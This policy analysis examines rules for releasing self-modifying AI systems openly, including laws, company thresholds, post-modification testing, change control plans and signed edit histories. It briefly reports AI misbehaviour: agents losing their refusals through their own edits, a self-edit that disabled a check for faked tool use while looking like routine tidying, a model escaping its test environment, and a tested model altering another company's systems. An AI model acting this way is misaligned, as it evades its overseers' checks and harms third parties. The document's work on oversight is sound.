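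These rules about high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the exception for systems that keep learning.

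It also has a transitional rule that exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before those dates from the requirements, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption could last for years, but a self-modifying system could lose it through its own edits, without its provider deciding to change anything.

### The United States has mostly left open models alone

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, produced the country's first detailed official review of open weights under an executive order from President Biden. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the report's chapter on policy options, compares restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness.

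NTIA's list of possible restrictions included staged release and government approval before publication. NTIA recognized that these might keep dangerous abilities from hostile countries and criminals. But other countries could publish similar models anyway, and some people argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects publishing model weights. Limits based on size could also miss real harms, because people were already making synthetic sexual images of children with models far below the 10-billion-parameter minimum in the government's definition of a powerful model.

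The report recommended monitoring open models and adding restrictions if the evidence changed. That advice suits self-modifying systems fairly well, since their risks are uncertain and may grow. But it depends on the government continuing to monitor them, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

In 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of frontier models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models, though the administration has published little about it. MacCarthy doubts that the review is truly voluntary for the companies it does cover, because those that refuse to cooperate risk export controls.

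MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exclude open-weight models from the review, and his best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, a closed Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. As MacCarthy describes the rules, that plan would exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the review, even though publishing the weights would make any fault harder to correct.

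Two bills in Congress would regulate hosted models more heavily than open ones. The blogger thezvi summarised them in *AI #179 Part 2* in July 2026, before reading the longer one in full. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and on the risks of using models internally, and disclose incidents. It would also create an emergency power to shut models down, and permanently override state laws on the subject. According to early readings thezvi describes, the act would in practice place no restrictions on open models, although a regulator could later change the thresholds.

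The shorter bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. It would apply only to models that companies host. This leaves out open models, including self-modifying ones, even though a model is hardest to stop once it has been released openly.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers open release as well as paid access, because letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than \$500 million in yearly revenue.

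SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They must also assess the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, so the law is relevant to automated AI research before any release.

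These duties depend on what the developer does. If a downloaded copy rewrites itself, the developer has not deployed a modified version, so it has nothing new to report. It would still have to report certain serious incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but with an open model it might never hear of them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, resembles California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The FRONTIER Act could override both laws.

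### China warns about both problems

China's binding rules apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues write that the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour, so they have little bearing on an agent that loses its safeguards while it works.

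Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2025, comes closer to the question. It warns that open release can pass a model's flaws on to everything people build from it, and can help criminals train malicious models. It also discusses loss of control, including the possibility of AI systems one day copying themselves and competing with people for power, and recommends keeping the means to intervene in an emergency.

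The Chinese framework treats open release and loss of control as real risks, while American federal policy on open models has so far mostly left those risks to developers. But the Chinese framework is guidance, and it doesn't set a capability level at which a developer must keep the weights private.

### Company thresholds for automated AI research

Company policies address self-improvement more directly than the laws do. In policies published in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for AI that does AI research and promised stronger safeguards for models that reach them.

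| Company | Research ability | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | Fits two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, into one year |
| OpenAI | Gives every researcher the equivalent of a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant; at a higher level, works as a superhuman research scientist | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
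| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

The companies set quite different thresholds for faster AI progress. Progress at double the historical rate would meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's requires roughly a fivefold increase. DeepMind's gives no number, so the company has more room to decide when it has been met. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is relevant to this kind of threshold, but it uses a more recent baseline, from a period when models were already improving quickly.

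Among other measures, all three policies require better protection against theft of the weights when a model passes the thresholds. A company that has to protect a model's weights from theft can't sensibly publish them, so the policies in effect rule out open release for these models, whether or not they have a separate rule about openness.

But the thresholds measure what a model can do for a large research organisation. A small model that edits its own weights to score slightly better at maths would fall far below them, as it should. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests because of notes it has stored would also fall far below them, since its ability to do AI research need not change. The policies address runaway progress but not accidents like this, which make the strongest case against open release.

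Company policies bind only the companies that wrote them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Outsiders often have no way to check whether a company has followed its own policy. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its safety framework.

### Meta's change of course

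Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. In the same statement he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

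Zuckerberg linked self-improvement to caution about open release only indirectly, though people sometimes read him as saying that Meta was closing its models because they had started to improve themselves. He presented self-improvement as a sign that superintelligence was in sight, and gave the safety problems of superintelligence as the reason for care. He named no level of self-improvement at which Meta would withhold weights. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best models private, since it had spent heavily on hiring researchers.

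Meta's releases since then fit a case-by-case approach, more cautious than in the Llama years but still allowing open release. MacCarthy reports that Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available through an API in July 2026 but kept its weights private, and that by August it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

### What did developers test before publishing weights?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025, its safety policy already listed self-improvement as a risk. The company tested the models for this risk with tasks such as fixing software, reproducing its engineers' code changes and replicating AI research papers, and concluded that they fell below its "High" threshold.

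To test what a well-equipped attacker might do after release, OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It found that even this version stayed below the "High" level in both. For self-improvement, OpenAI tested only how well the unmodified model could do AI research, not how much better it might become if someone trained it for that work.

Thinking Machines published the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Its own tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful requests in text, images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. One, Apollo Research, looked for signs of loss of control, including scheming (secretly pursuing other goals), sabotage, and awareness of being tested. In its account of these tests, the company does not mention any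 for self-improvement or automated AI research.

The company's approach to later changes was otherwise sensible. It assumed that users could remove the models' refusals, so it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and cyberattack tests on them. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

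Both companies thus tested what a person might deliberately turn the model into. To test how the model might change itself, they would have had to let it run for many rounds with a memory and a scaffold it could edit, then repeat the safety tests. This is not hard to arrange, since Shao and colleagues' coding experiment took only three rounds and used an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

Thinking Machines favours releasing future models in stages, starting with limited API access, then monitored public access and fine-tuning on its own servers, and finally published weights. At each stage, it wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The fine-tuning stage would be a good time to study models that change, because the company could still monitor them and revoke access. It has not yet decided what evidence should let a model move to the next stage, or which capability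 changes should prevent that move.

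## What release rules would follow from each position?

The evidence a developer should need before publishing a system depends on which position one takes on self-modification.

If the same rules apply to every AI system, the developer of a self-modifying agent tests it like any other system, including after hostile fine-tuning, and then decides whether to publish it. If self-modification calls for stricter rules, someone outside the company has to approve the release after seeing how the system behaves once it has changed itself. If the rules depend on capability, the developer decides about weaker systems, and an outside evaluator or a government agency decides about strong ones.

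| | Same rules for all | Stricter rules for any self-modifying system | Rules by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | An outside evaluator | The developer below a set limit, an evaluator or agency above it |
| On what evidence | Tests of the system as shipped and after hostile fine-tuning | The same tests, repeated after the system has modified itself | The highest capability anyone could get out of it, by any method |
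| What happens after release | The developer warns of faults and publishes better versions | Operators test new versions and keep a record of edits | The developer does the same as for any other open model; systems above the limit stay private |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is a fairly complete version of the capability approach. It would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It lists automated AI research among the dangers because such research could amplify the others. The rules would cover only models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations by companies that earn over \$500 million from AI or spend over \$1 billion on AI research. Those companies would have to hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't pick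 the most lenient one.

Those limits would exempt a university group that publishes a self-modifying scaffold. The exemption is sensible for most research code, but the scaffold might make somebody else's model much stronger, and nobody would have to test the two together.

Any of these rules that is meant to prevent catastrophes must sometimes block a release. thezvi argues that a law can't address catastrophic risks if it lets people publish whatever they like as long as it is open.

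### Tiered release

A release rule can allow degrees of openness. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it has shown that doing so is safe. They want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set the risk thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The developer could then make a "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about safety to evidence.

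Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model passes a threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer could limit downloads to researchers whose credentials it has checked. Özcan and colleagues compare this to UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data under security conditions. Another option is a sandbox, where researchers work with a model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

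The tiers were designed for open-weight models in general. For self-modifying systems, the most useful difference between them is who can see the edits a system makes to its own code.

| Access | Who can see and reverse the system's edits |
|---|---|
| Public download | Whoever runs each copy |
| Download for approved researchers | The researchers, who could agree to report what they find |
| Sandbox | The researchers and the host |
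| No outside access | The developer |

A single leak turns approved downloads into a public release. Suppose 200 researchers have copies and each has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of theirs. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$. A sandbox is safer and suits this kind of research well. Scientists studying how a system changes need to run, edit and inspect it, and they can do all of that on somebody else's computers if the host allows it.

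Regulators could also start testing before any comparable open system exists. NTIA says closed models are good indicators of what open models will later be able to do, and recommends auditing closed models that are ahead of open ones. If open models are a few months behind, an evaluator could let a closed model modify itself, see what goes wrong, and have a test ready when an open model catches up.

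### Judging weights, scaffolds and evolved versions separately

A developer can publish the weights, the self-modifying scaffold, or a finished version that self-modification produced. Deciding separately whether to release each one allows more openness than making a single decision about the whole package. For instance, a company might publish a scaffold and keep its strongest model private.

Components are difficult to assess separately because the risk often comes from combining weights with a scaffold. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 50.8% on the Polyglot programming exercises with its original scaffold and 93.3% with the scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved. If an evaluator tests each new component only with what is already public, they will attribute the jump to whichever of the two was released second.

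Under a better rule, evaluators would test each component in combination with the best publicly available components and with any that a competent outsider could build on a fixed budget. The evolved scaffold cost roughly \$1,000 in computing, so an evaluator with that budget could have built a similar one and measured the Qwen weights' score at about 93% before anyone published the scaffold.

Evolved versions need their own test because they work with other models. The same finished scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score to 96.9% without further changes. A developer could also remove the self-editing code and publish only the result, which would keep most of the gain but which a rule about self-modification would not cover.

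American law may also treat the components differently. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers model algorithms but not weights. A scaffold is ordinary program code, so a court might protect it more than weights. The paper also classes a restriction on open release as a "prior restraint" (government control of speech before publication), which American courts view with particular suspicion. A rule requiring approval before release would therefore probably face a legal challenge, even if it covered only weights.

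### Testing after self-modification

Evaluators can't test every version a system might become, but they can let it change and test the result. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Measure the system's dangerous abilities and its safeguards as shipped.
2. Let it modify itself in a sealed environment, with a fixed budget of time, computing and task attempts.
3. Test the best version on problems that played no part in the process, and repeat the safety tests.
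4. Compare those results with the limits for release.

The Polyglot scores show how much this could matter. Suppose a regulator forbids the open release of any system that scores above 80%. (The limit is invented, and a real one would measure something more dangerous than programming exercises.) Then

$$50.8\% < 80\% < 93.3\%$$

As shipped, the system scores 29 points below the limit and passes. After 24 self-edits and about 320 processor-hours, it scores 13 points above the limit and fails. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, but the final version solved at least 91% of the exercises it had not practised on, so it would still fail.

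The number of test problems matters more when a system is near the limit. A system with a true success rate of 75% on such problems would score above 80% by luck roughly 15% of the time on a 60-problem test, but about 3% of the time on a 225-problem test.

The budget is harder to choose because it should reflect what outsiders are likely to spend after release, and thousands of users may together spend far more than any evaluator. One option is to test at several budgets and project the trend. If a system reaches 60% on \$100 and 70% on \$1,000, a cautious evaluator would assume it could reach 80% on \$10,000. Gains in the published experiments tended to level off, so this projection would often overestimate the final score, which is safer than underestimating it.

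A single run isn't enough either, because copies of the same system develop differently. If one lineage in ten loses a particular safeguard, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At \$1,000 per run, that is \$29,000, which a large company can afford but a university group may not be able to.

The test for safeguards can take even less work. Shao and colleagues' coding agent would have failed it after three rounds of ordinary work. This part of the procedure deals with accidents, and it should apply to small systems as well as strong ones if people will give them real responsibilities.

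A system might also be bad at improving itself but easy for others to improve. GPT-6 Astra made a very small Qwen model much better at maths by editing its weights, while the small model's own edits were often useless. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends full-access audits, in which evaluators can change the model and look for the worst that fine-tuning could produce. The institute considers these audits one of the two most important tools for open models. They could naturally include letting the system modify itself. But once evaluators try every practical way of making a system more capable, they are applying the capability approach, and a fixed open model should go through the same audit.

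The sealed environment has to contain the system reliably. According to Tech Policy Press, cybersecurity researchers reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. An evaluator who encourages a system to rewrite itself should expect some changes that are hard to predict.

### Change control plans

Testing before release doesn't cover the changes a system undergoes afterward. For medical devices, including software, the US Congress addressed this problem in 2022 by giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking for permission each time.

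Under the FDA's final guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether the software will make them automatically, and whether they will affect all devices or only some. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests each new version must pass, and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination.

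The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the program retrain on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set. The manufacturer would need a new review to make the program look for tumours too.

The EU has a similar exception for systems that keep learning, but the provider of a hiring system there can assess its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews the company's plan. Outside review would be especially useful for self-modifying systems because the company that wants the flexibility would not decide how much is safe.

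Under such a plan, the developer of an open release can publish all the documents and build some of the checks into the software, but most of the plan needs an operator, a known person or organisation that runs the system and must answer for it.

| Part of the plan | What the developer can publish with an open system | What needs an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on edits | Default settings that block write access to tests and safety instructions | Keeping those settings on |
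| Tests of new versions | The test program and pass marks | Running the tests and rejecting versions that fail |
| Undoing bad changes | A tool that saves every version | Noticing the problem and restoring a good version |
| Reporting accidents | A form and an address | Sending the report |
| Emergency shutdown | A stop command | Using it, or obeying an order to use it |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, shows why the last row is difficult. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown if, for instance, an AI system's conduct led to at least ten deaths or \$100 million in damage. The order would have to reach someone who controls the system, and if there were thousands of private copies, the government would not know whom to send it to.

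A hospital or bank that downloads an open system can be a suitable operator because it is identifiable and usually has its own regulator. A rule could therefore leave the download open to everyone but require organisations in sensitive fields to have a change control plan before they turn on self-modification. This rule would not reach hobbyists or criminals, though default settings may still help with hobbyists. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can easily disable safeguards outside the model, but that these safeguards can still prevent accidents and misuse by unskilled people. A self-modifying agent should therefore be released with sandboxing turned on and its permission to edit its own safety checks disabled.

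### Signed edit histories and human approval

An operator who has to follow a plan also needs a way to show that it did. A signed edit history is one. Each time the system changes, the software records the edit and the test results, and computes a short fingerprint of the record:

$$h_{t+1} = H(h_t,\, e_t,\, r_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the fingerprint of the history so far, $e_t$ is the latest edit, $r_t$ is its test results, and $H$ is a standard function whose output changes if anyone alters its input. Whoever approves the new version signs the fingerprint with a private digital key. If someone changes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching and the signatures fail.

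This would help an investigator work out which edit caused an accident and who let it through. It can't show that an edit was safe or force anybody to keep a history. Someone who wants to hide an edit can make it on an unsigned copy and start a new record from there.

Human approval fits naturally after the software has tested an edit and before it adopts the change. In Fan and colleagues' sessions with Qwen3.5 27B, the model decided at that point whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. Having a person decide instead would take little time for weight edits, since each session lasted hours and produced at most one.

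Other systems change much faster. If an agent saves a note after every ten-minute job, and a person needs ten minutes to check each note, the agent needs a full-time reviewer. Operators would do better to let the agent collect changes in a trial copy and have the reviewer approve a new version once a day or once a week. The reviewer could then also see how the changes work together.

However, reviewers need test results as well as the edits themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the edit that disabled the check for faked tool use looked like routine tidying. Most reviewers would learn nothing from reading a change to a timing parameter in 48 layers of a model. Test results can also mislead. Fan and colleagues' check on reserved problems gave a nearly worthless edit the same score as the best one. Approval is useful mainly because it sets a regular time to stop and test, and makes someone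 responsible for doing so.

For open systems, the best place to check signatures is probably the hosting site. Hugging Face could show which evolved versions have a complete history, or refuse to host those without one. The UK AI Security Institute thinks methods for tracing models would be useful even though people can get around them with some effort, and that the main obstacle is building them into the platforms that distribute models. The check would have to be automatic because there are too many models to review by hand. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, which would take one person about 76 working years to review at an hour each.

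### Can the weights carry their own safeguards?

Any measure that depends on the operator fails if the operator doesn't care about it, so developers have looked for protections that stay in the model no matter who runs it.

One safeguard is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Özcan and colleagues also mention Deep-Lock, a proposal to encrypt a model's parameters so that only someone with the key can modify the model. If it worked, it could stop a model from editing its own weights, but it wouldn't prevent changes to the scaffold. They describe this kind of protection as early-stage.

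There is stronger evidence for filtering the training data, which means removing material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. In a joint study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it removed many harmless documents.

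According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. It does not build lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. This is a serious limitation here, because self-modifying agents have lost their refusals in experiments. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely connected, as in hacking and cyberdefence.

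Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Filtering had some value, since the model fails twice as many of the tasks as it otherwise would, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill presumably comes from general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

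The same problem is worse for self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself by writing better tools for viewing and editing files, which any good programmer could do. A developer would have to remove most of a model's programming ability to prevent this kind of self-modification, and then few people would want the model.

Directly editing weights requires more specialised knowledge, so a developer could try to filter out research on how to do it. But users could easily restore that knowledge. Fan and colleagues gave their model a ready-made function for weakening one direction in a weight matrix, so it didn't have to work out the formula. Anyone who publishes a scaffold could include the same function and a page of instructions.

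Filtering is more promising as a limit on what self-modification can achieve. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses won't learn about them by improving its file editor. With internet access, it might look the information up and store it, so evaluators should include web access in the test after self-modification. Even so, filtering would probably protect against the worst outcomes better than trying to stop the model from changing itself.

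### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will start with 14 days. The Greek news site ot.gr (2026) adds that regulators could extend the period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction, and says it would also allow time for more thorough safety tests.

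A 90-day wait would slow progress by less than 90 days, because the company's researchers could keep using the previous model. Let $w$ be the length of the wait, and let $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ be the speed of research with each model. The time lost is

$$w\left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Time lost if it makes research 5 times as fast |
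|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 72 days |

An advantage of the rule is that it slows progress most when a new model would speed it up most, but the 14-day version has very little effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it wholly inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether. He supposes that a runaway process might need six more generations of models. On the figures above, six 14-day waits would delay it by one to two months in total, and six 90-day waits by six to 14 months. The longer delay helps only if companies use it to make their models safer.

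The waiting period applies to a company's use of its own model. If the company published the weights on the first day, anyone else could immediately use them for AI research, so the rule makes sense only if the weights stay private for at least as long as the wait. Theft of the weights would defeat the rule in the same way. Anthropic has used a delay in its next training run to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

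Open models would complicate the rule even if every leading company obeyed it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the first closed model that matched it became public. Under a 90-day rule that ran from public release, the closed model's developer would have had to wait another 26 days, while anyone with enough computers could have started using Kimi. The actual clock would start when training ended, so the overlap would be shorter or might disappear. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would not apply to most people who download an open model.

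Regulators also could not simply extend the 60-day wait to self-modifying scaffolds. If each of the 80 rounds in a Darwin Gödel Machine run needed such a pause, the run would take more than 13 years. Operators would ignore the rule, and nobody could check whether they were complying.

Another of Amodei's principles matters more for open release. As Parekh describes it, governments or licensed testers would have to examine frontier models and could block both their release and training inside the company. A tester with that power could require a trial of self-modification and refuse publication if the trial went badly, but it would have to act before the weights were public.

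### OpenAI's standards

OpenAI made two sets of proposals in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capability that would cover only the few well-resourced laboratories with the strongest models. He writes that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He also says that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response instead of leading in capability.

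*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the second set, which OpenAI published on 21 September. The company wants countries to agree on how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. The standards would also specify which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how companies should classify and report incidents. OpenAI says these standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to make them law.

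Shared measurements would help with every rule discussed so far. Two evaluators could now let the same system modify itself and reach different conclusions because they chose different budgets or tests. But a measurement doesn't stop a release unless a government or company attaches a limit to it, and OpenAI's international proposal leaves setting those limits to others.

The measurements also don't exist yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out OpenAI's national plan, which depends on metrics for self-improvement and a pool of certified assessors. In a review of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that both still have to be created, which it expects to take several years. If so, the first rules for releasing self-modifying systems will have to rely on cruder tests, such as the fixed-budget trial, until better ones are available.

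Once the weights are public, the standards for research inside companies no longer apply to most users. Two parts of those standards could still be useful, though users could ignore both. Developers could build the triggers for human review into the published scaffold, so that an agent pauses by default before editing its own tests. Operators who want to report an accident would also have a common format and somewhere to send the report.

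### Scheduled open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, wants American companies to publish more models. Writing for the institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose giving leading companies the protection they want from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

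The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and hard to plan around. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Regular American releases could make the average open system safer if users moved to models with better safeguards. They would not help where users deliberately remove the safeguards.

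The plan's proponents admit that it works only for a narrow range of models. A model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that it threatens the company's intellectual property. Testing after self-modification could narrow that range further. Under the hypothetical 80% limit, a model that starts at about 50% on Polyglot may exceed the limit after improving its scaffold, and a weaker model would attract few users.

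Under a marginal risk rule, the evaluator could let the new American model and the best existing open model modify themselves with the same budget, and compare the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is Chinese and already public, reaches 96.9% with the evolved scaffold. An American model that reached 95% would exceed the fixed limit but add little to what people can already do. The usual objection to marginal risk is that many small additions can add up to a large one. A regulator could therefore also set an upper limit that no open release may exceed, whatever else is available.

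A schedule would help testing because evaluators would know months in advance when a model was due and could reserve the computers and staff for a proper trial. But it could also put pressure on them to pass a model on time, so the law should let the evaluator postpone a release without the company losing its antitrust protection. Otherwise the company would have a strong reason to dispute every bad result.

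This plan gives developers no more control over published copies than any other, but it does give them a steady supply of replacements. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who finds a dangerous fault in an open model can stop new downloads and make the old version obsolete by publishing a safer one. That would work better if users already expected a new model every few months. Switching is harder with a self-modifying system, though, because its owner may not want to lose the notes, tools and skills it has built up. Developers could let users move these to the new version, but would need to test them again first, because they might contain the fault.
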